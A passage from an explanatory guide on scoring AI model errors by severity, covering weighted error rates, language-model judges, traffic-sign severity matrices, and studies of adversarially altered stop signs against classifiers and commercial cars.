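severe-error rate = ordinary error rate × share of errors that are severe.

If the same share of every model's errors were severe, scoring severe errors separately would rank the models in the same order as the ordinary error rate. In the invented example, that share rises from 4% to 14%. Studies of real models disagree about how much it varies.

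An early attempt to grade errors one by one used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that was long the standard test for image classifiers. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on a version of the test that allows several correct labels per image. A panel of five reviewers excluded 298 of them because the model's answer was right or defensible, or because the original label was faulty. The panel rated 40.7% of the remaining 378 as major. The share was similar for a second model, at 35.7%.

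"Major" here means that someone who knows the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. Calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle is a major mistake, though it hurts nobody. Confusing an edible mushroom with a poisonous lookalike would probably count as minor. The review is more useful as a warning about labels, since 44% of the apparent mistakes turned out on inspection not to be mistakes. A team should inspect its severe errors the same way before counting them.

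Vasudevan and colleagues also published a set of 68 images on which several of the best models made major mistakes, and argued that future models should get nearly all of them right. The set is useful for checking whether a later model still makes these mistakes.

#### Twenty-one language models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) reports much larger differences. The study put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Other language models scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly invented, such as a court case that never happened). The scale measures how badly an answer would mislead a reader, not whether it would hurt anyone.

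To summarise each model's severe errors, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10ᵇ, so a low b means that the errors become rarer only slowly as they get worse. The 21 models form 210 pairs. In 85 of these, the two error rates were within five percentage points of each other but the values of b differed clearly, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. That count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scores. With the model judges' scores alone, it was 31. The rating study that Wang describes had three people score only 519 answers, so the lower figure is the safer one to quote.

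The study's main example shows how b can mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, and they had practically the same rate of errors at level 3 or above, 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions, or 17 answers each out of about 4,000. At level 2.5 or above, DeepSeek had fewer errors than Ministral, 11,028 per million against 18,291. But b makes DeepSeek look far more dangerous, because its value was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. At those values, each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

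The slopes differ partly because Wang's method chooses a separate starting point for each model. In the full results, the line for DeepSeek starts at a severity of 0.5 and the line for Ministral at 2.5, so DeepSeek's slope describes all of its errors and Ministral's describes only its worst ones. A buyer who compared values of b would reject DeepSeek for no good reason.

Wang reports several other problems openly:

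- The judges often disagreed. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores, was 0.374 for single scores and 0.545 for the average of two.
- The ranking of models by b depends on the nine-level scale. When Wang merged the levels into seven or five, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.43 and 0.16.
- The number of pairs that differ ranges from 7 to 58, depending on how the study combines the two judges' scores.
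- Larger models seemed to have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and b. With every line starting at 1.5, the correlation became +0.84.

Wang attributes the reversal to larger models making fewer small slips, while a larger fraction of their remaining errors are fabrications. That may be right, but the trend is no basis for choosing a model because its direction depends on the starting point.

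The plain counts are better evidence. Wang compared the number of errors at level 3 or above in pairs of models with similar error rates and found significant differences in 58 pairs after correcting for multiple comparisons. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Kimi-K2 both got about 61% of questions wrong, but the judges found about 39 severe errors for Llama and 20 for Kimi in roughly 4,000 answers each. Some of the 58 differences may be due to scoring, because the second judge often failed to score answers from small models. Phi-3.5-mini received two scores on only 95 of its 4,000 answers.

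Severe errors also seem to have different causes from mild ones. In the human ratings, fabrications made up 39% of the most severe errors but none of the mildest, 71% of which were failures to recall a fact correctly. Wang tried to predict each model's severe errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones, and the predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models. A team that wants to know its model's severe-error rate has to test for severe errors directly.

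#### Answers about building regulations

Severity made almost no difference in He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, which tested a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. Each of its 150 questions had a weight of 3 if a wrong answer could threaten life, such as the width of an escape stair, 2 if it concerned compliance, and 1 otherwise. If wᵢ is the weight of question i, and eᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the weighted error rate is

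Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Over 97 runs of the system under different conditions, this was on average only half a percentage point above the ordinary error rate. It was higher in 71 runs, lower in 17 and equal in 9. The study gives a confidence interval for the difference in 95 of the runs; 87 of these intervals include zero, and the other eight lie above it. Errors were slightly more common on the life-safety questions, but in most runs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The runs also share the same 150 questions, so their results are not independent.

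Before taking this as evidence against weighting, it helps to ask how large the difference could have been. The weights of all 150 questions add up to 386, an average of 2.57. If every error fell on a life-safety question, each would count as 3 instead of 2.57, and the weighted rate would be

3 × 150 / 386 = 1.166

times the ordinary one. The weights could therefore have raised the error rate by at most 17%, and they actually raised it by about 4%. Even in the worst case, an ordinary error rate of 10% would have become only 11.7%.

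The limit is so low because most of the questions were about life safety. With these weights, a total of 386 is possible only if at least 86 of the 150 questions had a weight of 3. If just 15 had a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1, the total would be 180 and the weighted rate could be as much as 2.5 times the ordinary rate. Raising the top weight would not have helped much, because the ratio could not exceed 150/86, or about 1.74, however large that weight was.

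The weighted rate could have been further below the ordinary rate than above it. If all the errors had been on questions with a weight of 1, it would have been 61% lower than the ordinary rate. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the system's errors were not mostly harmless, but weak evidence that they were not concentrated on the most dangerous questions.

The weights were also unreliable. A blind second rating matched the first for only 91 of the 150 questions (kappa 0.226). Random mistakes in the weights tend to hide a real skew, because they give some dangerous questions low weights and some harmless ones high weights.

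Both studies are consistent with the expectation that separate scoring adds the most when severe errors are a small share of all errors, as in Wang's data and in most traffic. The ordinary error rate then hardly depends on them. Separate scoring adds less when most of the test questions are dangerous, because the ordinary error rate is already close to a severity score.

### Same ranking, half the coverage

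Weights can change what a team should do even when they leave the order of several methods unchanged. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied how many of a model's answers about medical images a hospital could accept without human review. A confidence estimator scores each answer, and the hospital accepts every answer above a threshold. Coverage here is the share of all answers that the hospital can accept while no more than 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

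For the weighted version, the researchers put each type of question into one of three harm tiers. If S is the set of accepted answers, the weighted error rate must satisfy

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≤ 0.20, with both sums over S,

and coverage becomes the sum of wᵢ over S divided by the sum over all answers. Questions with a high weight therefore count for more in both the errors and the workload. The table gives the coverage of one leading estimator for each dataset, along with the answering models' accuracy.

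| Dataset | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 3, 9 | Accuracy, low-harm questions | Accuracy, high-harm questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (scans and X-rays) | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 79.3% | 43.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of image) | 10.9% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 38.1% | 50.4% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | none in the set | 33.7% |

Within each dataset, the estimators ranked in almost the same order under all three sets of harm weights, so a researcher choosing between them could have ignored harm. A hospital planning its staff would still need to consider it, because the best coverage on SLAKE fell from about a third of the workload to a fifth under steep weights.

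On SLAKE, the models were much worse at high-harm questions, so these made up 14.9% of the dataset but only 5.3% of the answers that the best estimator accepted. Moderate-harm questions made up 68.3% of the accepted answers and low-harm questions 26.4%. On GMAI-MMBench, the models were better at diagnosing diseases than at judging image quality, so giving more weight to diagnosis slightly increased coverage. A team can't assume which pattern its own model will follow.

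These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same answers they used to measure coverage. A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician did. The analysis shows that coverage can depend heavily on the weights, but it does not establish the right coverage for a hospital.

### Weighting errors in scanned text

The character error rate, the usual measure for software that reads scanned text, can also hide harmful mistakes. It is q/m, where q is the number of characters that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the output, and m is the length of the correct text. Misreading "strategically" as "strategicallv" counts as one edit, and so does getting one letter of an agency's acronym wrong. A reader can easily repair the first mistake, but the second may lead them to look up the wrong agency.

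Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, replace the count with a sum of severities:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m.

Each severity lies between 0, for a change that makes no difference, and 1, for a false reading that looks perfectly normal. A language model rates every edit on a five-level scale from 0 to 4, and the formula uses the probabilities it gives to the levels instead of just the likeliest one:

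s = Σₖ (k/4) pₖ.

If the model gives level 1 a probability of 60% and level 2 a probability of 40%, the severity is 0.35. In one real line of 35 characters, six edits gave an ordinary error rate of 0.171. Two of the edits had zero severity, and three belonged to a single wrong word that accounted for most of the total severity of 1.90. Dividing that total by the 35 characters gives a weighted rate of 0.054.

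The researchers asked readers to choose between two transcriptions of the same line, using pairs that the weighted rate and the ordinary rate had ranked in opposite orders. The most important comparison is with a normalised error rate, which ignores punctuation, spacing and capitals, because many benchmarks already use one. English readers agreed with the weighted rate on 71% of pairs and with the normalised rate on 58%. Chinese readers agreed with them on 78% and 60%. Vietnamese readers agreed with the two about equally often, at 79% and 80%.

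For whole transcriptions, however, the normalised rate matched readers' ratings at least as well as the weighted rate. Its rank correlations were 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76 for the weighted rate. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend keeping the normalised rate as the overall score. Severity is more useful for deciding which errors to check first. When they sorted edits by severity, the top 10% of the list contained 81% to 92% of the damage that readers would have found by checking the worst 10%. Sorting by each edit's share of the ordinary error rate found 29% to 55%.

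The readers used the same five-level scale as the model, or guidelines based on that scale. The study therefore tests whether the model applies the scale as people do, not whether the scale captures the harm that a misread contract or prescription could cause.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

A severity score can also improve simply because models become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present gains in general capability as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the title. The paper proposes that safety research focus on goals that are measurably distinct from general capability.

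A team choosing a classifier can use the severe-error rate even if it closely follows accuracy. When fewer stop signs are missed, a cyclist at a junction is just as safe whether the classifier got better at stop signs in particular or at reading signs in general. But a research group that says its training method makes models safer has to show more than a lower severe-error rate, for example by comparing models with the same ordinary error rate.

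The product formula from earlier helps to separate general improvement from a change specific to severe errors. If the ordinary error rate and the severe-error rate both halve, the share of errors that are severe has not changed, and general improvement is enough to explain the result. If the severe-error rate halves while the ordinary error rate stays the same, that share has fallen, and general improvement does not explain the result.

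Even a high correlation across many models allows exceptions. Wu and colleagues' medical safety scores, for example, correlated only partly with general benchmark scores. A company usually releases one model at a time, often after further training for a narrow purpose, and needs to know whether that model is an exception.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Nearly all of these scores depend on someone rating severity, and teams with thousands of answers to rate may be tempted to use a language model instead. Language models can be good at judging whether an answer is right. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's labels matched a person's on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers. But running it again with the same instructions changed 5.5% of its labels, which would be a large error for a team measuring a severe-error rate below 1%.

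Rating severity is harder. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity ratings with human labels for 100 conversations between a client and a simulated counsellor. The model and the people agreed on whether a conversation was harmful in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. The two results are consistent because agreement by chance is high when nearly everything gets the same label. If two raters each call 90% of cases harmful at random, they agree 82% of the time. An actual agreement of 88% then gives

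κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same effect when judges labelled almost every answer "safe". Judges agreed most about things they could observe directly, such as whether a model had refused a request involving violence, and were particularly inconsistent about cultural sensitivity.

Model judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on 50 answers to medical questions with missing information. Using several judges didn't solve this, because a tied vote counted as acceptance. Requiring all four to approve seemed to work better, though the sample is too small to be sure.

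Wang's judges were too harsh instead. In a pilot with 100 answers, they rated nine at level 3 or above, and a human expert agreed with only two of those ratings. They missed none that the expert considered severe. False alarms like these are hard to avoid when severe errors are rare. If 0.5% of answers are severely wrong, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 2% of the others, four out of five of its flags will be false. Scoring the worst of several answers makes false alarms more likely. Given ten harmless answers, such a judge would wrongly flag at least one 18% of the time.

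False alarms can distort comparisons between models when some models get more of them than others. In Wang's study, an expert checked 340 of the judges' moderate ratings and found that a third were too high, with the share for individual models ranging from 15% to 55%. Chance could explain most of that range, because the expert checked only 20 ratings per model, but a team comparing two models should still check a sample from each.

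The judge may also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that grade student essays and found that they differed widely in harshness, as untrained people do. It also found that providers replaced models without notice, and that one model disappeared during the study. Nguyen and Zang's provider replaced their judge too, so they could compare severities only within one version. They trained a small model to imitate the judge, and its ratings matched readers' almost as well as the judge's did. Anyone can run the small model on their own computer, so no provider can change it.

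A practical arrangement is to have a model judge sort the answers and people review everything it flags as severe. They should also review a random sample of the rest, because a lenient judge will leave some severe answers unflagged. To detect changes in how harshly the judge scores, the team can keep a few dozen answers with agreed human ratings and have the judge rescore them before each round of tests.

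### What to report

A short table can hold everything a reader needs to compare two models. For the invented sign classifiers, it would look like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 2.50% (250 of 10,000) | 1.16% (116 of 10,000) |
| Severe errors, all photographs | 10 of 10,000 | 16 of 10,000 |
| Severe errors, stop signs only | 10 of 1,000 | 16 of 1,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 photographs, weights 1, 5, 25 | 65 | 58 |
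| Cost per 1,000 photographs, weights 1, 10, 100 | 160 | 188 |

The severe count can reasonably be divided by the number of photographs or by the number of stop signs. Dividing by all photographs gives a severe-error rate of 0.10% for the old version and 0.16% for the new one, but a team could halve that rate by adding 10,000 photographs of bend signs to the test. Dividing by the number of stop signs prevents this, because it counts only the photographs in which this severe error was possible. Small counts such as 10 and 16 also need confidence intervals.

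The team should choose the two sets of weights before testing, and the sets should differ enough to represent people who really disagree. Here they give opposite results, so the choice of version depends on how much worse a missed stop sign is than a mild error. The team should report this, along with the severe-error weight at which the preference changes, which is 37 if the weights for mild and moderate errors stay at 1 and 5. If both sets had favoured the same version, the exact weights would matter less. Readers would still need the count of severe errors, because two sets that both give severe errors low weights can favour a model that misses more stop signs.

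Beneath the table, the team should state who or what rated the errors. If a model rated any of them, the team should also give the model's version and how often people agreed with it about severe errors. The team should publish the confusion matrix and the severity matrix so that readers can apply their own weights.

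## A worked example with traffic signs

Gao and colleagues scored real sign classifiers by the severity of their errors and published enough detail for readers to check most of the arithmetic. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs showing 43 types of sign. They used half of its 12,630 test images to set each model's weight when combining several, and the other 6,315 to evaluate the results.

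### From severity matrix to safety score

Their FMEA worksheet lists eight failure modes, including missing and late outputs, but they scored only cases where the model mistakes one sign for another. With 43 types of sign, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible mistakes, each with its own entry in the severity matrix. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 means a minor effect that is unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 means a possible serious accident. These are the entries for five of the signs. "Danger" is the general warning sign.

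| True sign | Output "stop" | Output "danger" | Output "go right" | Output "60" | Output "120" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Danger | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Speed limit 120 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

The three levels have weights of 0, 1 and 10. The risk score is the total weight of all the errors divided by the number of images, which is the average cost per test from the previous section. The safety score is

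1 / (1 + risk score).

VGG16, one of the neural networks in the study, has an accuracy of 97.37%, which means 166 errors. Of these, 20 were severe (level 2) and 62 minor (level 1), leaving 84 at level 0. Its scores are therefore

risk score = (20 × 10 + 62 × 1) / 6,315 = 262 / 6,315 = 0.0415,

safety score = 1 / 1.0415 = 96.02%.

EfficientNetB0, a newer network, made 17 severe and 27 minor errors, for a risk score of 197 / 6,315 = 0.0312 and a safety score of 96.97%. (The paper prints 96.98%.)

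| | VGG16 | EfficientNetB0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.37% | 98.13% | |
| All errors | 166 | 118 | −29% |
| Severe errors | 20 | 17 | −15% |
| Minor errors | 62 | 27 | −56% |
| Errors at level 0 | 84 | 74 | −12% |
| Total weight | 262 | 197 | −25% |
| Safety score | 96.02% | 96.97% | |

EfficientNetB0 is better on every line, but severe errors fell by about half as much as errors overall, which fell by 29%. A developer who knew only the overall figure would expect a similar fall in severe errors. The safety score doesn't make this difference clear either, because minor errors account for 35 of the 65 points by which the total weight fell.

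The two halves of the test set give some reason to doubt that 20 and 17 differ by more than chance. EfficientNetB0 scored 98.14% on the half that the researchers used to set weights, so its score varied more between halves than the two networks' scores differ on the evaluation half.

The safety score is also easy to misread as the percentage of outputs that are safe. With these weights, a network that made a severe error on every image would still score 1/11, or 9%, and one that made a minor error on every image would score 50%. Near the top of the scale, each additional severe error lowers the score by about 0.16 percentage points, so a network could misread six more stop signs as speed limits and lose less than one percentage point.

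### When the more accurate model makes more severe errors

Gao and colleagues also combined VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 with an older network, AlexNet. Each network gives every type of sign a probability. The combined system multiplies each probability by the network's weight, adds up the results for each type of sign, and outputs the type with the highest total. The researchers set the weights in two ways. In one, they made each network's weight inversely proportional to its risk score, which gave EfficientNetB0 57% of the total weight. In the other, they gave GPT-4o, a language model, the severity matrix and the networks' confusion matrices and asked it to choose the weights.

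GPT-4o's weights gave an accuracy of 98.50%, with 13 severe errors, 42 minor ones and 40 at level 0. The risk-based weights gave 98.40%, with 11 severe errors, 24 minor ones and 66 at level 0. The more accurate scheme produced more severe errors, but a difference of two is far too small to show which is safer. The risk-based weights gave lower accuracy only because they produced more errors at level 0.

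The gaps are larger when someone alters the images. The researchers altered photographs from ArTS, a separate collection with 24 types of sign. They used a standard method that adjusts the pixels in ten small steps, each chosen to make the right answer less likely. Neither VGG16 nor EfficientNetB0 had made a severe error on the original photographs. On the altered ones, EfficientNetB0 was more accurate, at 92.14% against 90.24%, but made 40 severe errors against VGG16's 26. The published scores imply that there were about 5,400 images, so EfficientNetB0 made roughly 100 fewer errors in total but 14 more that were severe.

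On the German signs, the same attack reduced VGG16's accuracy to 56.77% and EfficientNetB0's to 55.47%, but this time VGG16 made more of the severe errors, 195 to EfficientNetB0's 118. The results therefore don't show that EfficientNetB0 tends to fail more dangerously.

Under attack, two ways of combining the three networks had nearly the same accuracy on the German signs but very different numbers of severe errors. Simple majority voting was 61.74% accurate and made 338 severe errors, while the risk-based scheme was 62.20% accurate and made 48. On the original images, majority voting made 16 severe errors and the risk-based scheme made 14. The gap under attack probably comes from majority voting's fallback rule, which used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed. AlexNet alone made 539 severe errors under this attack. Three-way disagreements were probably rare on clear photographs,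 so the choice of fallback hardly mattered there.

An attacker would need access to the image file to change pixels this way, so these figures don't estimate how often a car would misread a sign on the road. They do show that two systems can have nearly the same accuracy while one makes seven times as many severe errors.

### A stop sign read as "danger"

All these counts depend on the severity matrix, and some of its entries are hard to defend. Gao and colleagues rate a stop sign read as "danger" at level 0. A car that obeyed the wrong label might slow down, but it would enter the junction without stopping. They also rate a stop sign read as "go right" at level 0, although the car would then turn without stopping, possibly across a cyclist's path. Their matrix for ArTS puts a stop sign read as "front or right" at level 1, so they rated very similar mistakes differently in the two collections.

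Level 0 also looks too lenient for the opposite mistake, reading a "danger" sign as "stop", because a car that stops on a fast road for no reason may be hit from behind.

Two invented classifiers, C and D, show how much such entries matter. They were tested on 1,000 photographs of the five signs, and the table lists every kind of mistake they made. The revised matrix moves a stop sign read as "danger" or "go right" to level 2 and is otherwise unchanged.

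| Mistake | Published level | Revised level | Errors by C | Errors by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as "60" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stop read as "danger" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Stop read as "go right" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed limit 60 read as "120" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed limit 120 read as "danger" | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| All errors | | | 13 | 13 |
| Total weight, published levels | | | 48 | 14 |
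| Total weight, revised levels | | | 58 | 94 |
| Safety score, published levels | | | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| Safety score, revised levels | | | 94.5% | 91.4% |

Both classifiers are 98.7% accurate. D looks much safer than C under the published levels, even though D missed eight stop signs and C missed only three, but C is safer under the revised levels.

The same correction could reverse the ranking of the real networks. EfficientNetB0's total weight is 65 points below VGG16's, and moving an error from level 0 to level 2 adds 10 points. If EfficientNetB0 misread seven more stop signs in these two ways than VGG16 did, the correction would give VGG16 the better score. Gao and colleagues report totals for each level but not the confusion matrices, so readers can't check whether this happened.

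Raters who fill in 1,806 entries by hand will almost inevitably make some mistakes. A team can reduce the work by grouping the signs by how the car responds to them. If the 43 signs lead to only eight different actions, such as stopping or keeping below a given speed, raters have 8 × 7 = 56 pairs of actions to rate. One pair would be "stop" and "proceed with care", and most raters would consider it harmful to confuse the two.

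### Costs from fines and classes from traffic law

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) connects signs to actions in this way and expresses the cost of each mistake in euros. It bases the costs on estimates for traffic violations, including fines and damage to vehicles. Mistaking one sign for another costs nothing if both call for the same action.

They also use the costs while the car is driving. An ordinary classifier outputs the most probable sign. Liu and colleagues instead estimate how costly each possible label could turn out to be, and choose the one with the lowest average cost in the worst cases, which in their tests were the worst 10%. Suppose a blurred sign has a 95% chance of being a speed limit and a 5% chance of being a stop sign. Driving through a stop sign costs €40,000 and stopping for a speed limit sign costs €5,000. (These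 numbers are invented.)

| Car treats the sign as | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | €2,000 | €20,000 |
| Stop | €4,750 | €5,000 |

The €20,000 comes from the worst 10% of cases, in half of which a car that assumed a speed limit would have driven through a stop sign. "Speed limit" is both the most probable label and the choice with the lowest average cost, so the car would choose "stop" only under the worst-case rule.

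As the car gets closer, it repeats the calculation and averages the results, giving recent views more weight. It acts once the lowest cost falls below a chosen limit. A strict limit can delay the decision until the car has little room to brake.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of ten types of German traffic sign with added blur and noise. The method increased the share of correct actions by nearly 20% compared with using the most probable label. When the image was very poor, it usually chose a sign that calls for slow, careful driving, which also gives the car more time to identify the real sign. The test involved no driving, and random noise only roughly approximates glare or dirt.

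Fines and repair bills are easier to check than a rating from 0 to 2, but neither measures how badly a cyclist is hurt. The fine for ignoring a stop sign is also a poor measure of how dangerous a particular junction is. A team could still use these amounts to look for inconsistencies in its ratings. For instance, if ignoring a stop sign carries a substantial fine, the team should recheck a rating of 0 for any mistake that leads to it.

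Traffic law can also help decide which classes a model needs to tell apart. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) uses the German road traffic regulations to group objects by what the law requires a driver to do about them, such as letting pedestrians cross at a crossing. It then arranges the classes in a tree, using the official catalogue of penalties to place any class that could go in more than one position. The result has 39 legal classes.

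Mori and colleagues apply this to objects such as buses and animals and leave types of traffic sign to future work, but the idea extends easily to signs. A stop sign and a general warning sign impose different duties, so they can't share a class, and confusing them can't be assumed harmless. Mori and colleagues found that most confusions between their legal classes would lead directly to breaking a rule. They also point out that direction matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. A severity matrix can record that difference because it has a separate entry for each direction, unlike a single measure of how similar two classes are.

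*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) turns 34 Russian signs into rules that a program can check in a driving simulator. Three of the signs mark a secondary road and have the same legal effect, so they share one type of test. Most of the rules also exist in other countries. Turkey has an equivalent for all 34 signs, and France has one for 84% of them. A team that sells cars in several countries therefore has to check its matrix against each country's rules.

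Duties can also depend on the situation. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that retrieves the legal provisions for a given scene, such as an urban road, and uses a language model to sort them into required and forbidden behaviour. A team could use such a list as a first draft and have a person check each rule. The law still doesn't determine how severe a failure is, because breaking the same rule can lead to a driver hitting someone in one case but not in another.

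### From a wrong label to a car that fails to stop

Raters fill in a severity matrix on the assumption that the car acts on the label. Real cars combine many labels with other information, so a single wrong label may have no effect, or a worse effect than the raters expected.

Timing matters because the car has to start braking early enough. Ignoring any delay in reacting, the braking distance is

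d = v² / 2a,

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 16 metres if it brakes hard (6 m/s²) and 28 metres if it brakes more gently (3.4 m/s²). Misreading the stop sign at 60 metres does no harm if the car reads it correctly at 40. If it first reads the sign correctly at 10 metres, it can't stop in time, although a test on separate photographs would count that last reading as a success.

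The car also photographs the same sign many times. Suppose it takes ten pictures before it has to brake, and the classifier has an independent 10% chance of missing the sign in each one. The chance of missing it in all ten is one in ten billion. But if low sun hides the sign throughout 1% of approaches, the car will miss it on at least 1% of approaches, however many pictures it takes. Extra pictures don't correct errors that last for a whole approach, so a team needs video of whole approaches to find out whether its classifier makes them.

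If a car acts on any single reading, each extra picture the camera takes of an advertisement is another chance to misread it as "stop" and brake unnecessarily. Designers can guard against this by requiring several readings in a row, but the car then reacts later to real signs. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, has a setting that requires four.

Other parts of the car can also cancel an error or make it worse:

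| Part of the car | How it can help | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Map | It shows a stop sign that the camera missed | It is out of date, and the car rejects a correct reading of a new sign |
| Radar or LiDAR | It detects the cyclist, and the car brakes in an emergency | It fails in the same spray as the camera |
| Brakes | A gradual stop leaves time to correct a false reading | A sudden stop for a false sign causes a crash from behind |
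| Driver | A driver who has seen the real sign overrules the car | A driver who trusts the car has stopped watching |

The classifier's severe errors still matter because several of these safeguards may fail together. For example, fog that hides a stop sign from the classifier may also hide the cyclist from the driver.

### Altered stop signs, from photographs to real cars

Research on altered signs is the best-documented example of the gap between model and vehicle. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their model had classified the unaltered sign correctly every time, but it classified the stickered one as a 45 speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car.

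The car in this experiment carried only a smartphone camera, and the classifier's output did not affect the driving. The classifier was small and recognized 17 types of sign with 91% accuracy. The researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the average success rate fell to 70%.

A car has to find a sign in the whole scene before it can read it, using software called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that common detectors still recognised altered signs of this kind, but Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to fool one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed limit signs that consistently misled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions.

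It was still unclear whether fooling a detector would keep a car from stopping. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed altered stop signs from different distances and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then used these failure rates in a simulation of a car with software for tracking signs, planning and braking. The detectors missed the signs between 5% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the detector and how the sign was altered. The simulated car still never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

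Tracking and braking distance explain the result. The detectors failed mostly when the sign was far away. In one case, a car travelling at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracking software had already registered the sign when the car had to brake. But when Wang and colleagues designed alterations with the whole vehicle in mind, the simulated car ignored the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The earlier result showed only that those particular alterations were ineffective, not that cars were safe from altered signs in general.

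In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), members of the same group then tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector and tried 30 combinations of car, type of sign and alteration, three times each. The alteration had no effect in 28 combinations. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the researchers informed its manufacturer. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies, which had mostly used research models.

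How cars store signs may be part of the explanation. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An alteration meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. The design that protects against missed signs therefore makes false ones more likely to take effect. A severity matrix for a car that remembers signs should treat false stop signs as a serious case in their own right.

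These tests are closer to real use than tests on a laboratory classifier, but they have several limits. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather, and only two of the cars recognised stop signs. They judged success by what the car displayed to the driver, so the tests don't show whether a car would have braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

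### When the label is right and the driving is wrong

A car can also read a sign correctly and disobey it. Smirnova and colleagues' simulator provides the signs directly, which removes recognition errors, so any failure comes from the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The researchers designed each scenario so that the car has to decide to comply. For example, the forbidden road may be the shortest way to the destination.

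Eight standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, averaged over 29 types of scenario. Nobody had given these planners explicit traffic rules, which makes the low scores less surprising. But the usual measures didn't reveal the problem. The planner that reached its destination most often, in 73.7% of runs, had the lowest score once it also had to obey the sign.

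Smirnova and colleagues then trained one planner on examples of lawful driving, which raised its score from 5.9% to 72.3%. The planner broke the target rule in only 3.4% of runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but failed to arrive. For one sign, a count of broken rules alone would have given a perfect result, because the planner complied every time, yet it crashed in 37.5% of runs.

They also repeated some runs without identifying the sign to the planner. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, except at pedestrian crossings, where it stayed at 100% because the planner could still use the road markings and the pedestrians. Only 20 runs with each version involved a crossing, and compliance at crossings was about 81% in the full test, so the perfect result is probably partly luck. It is still a good example of other information making up for a missing sign.

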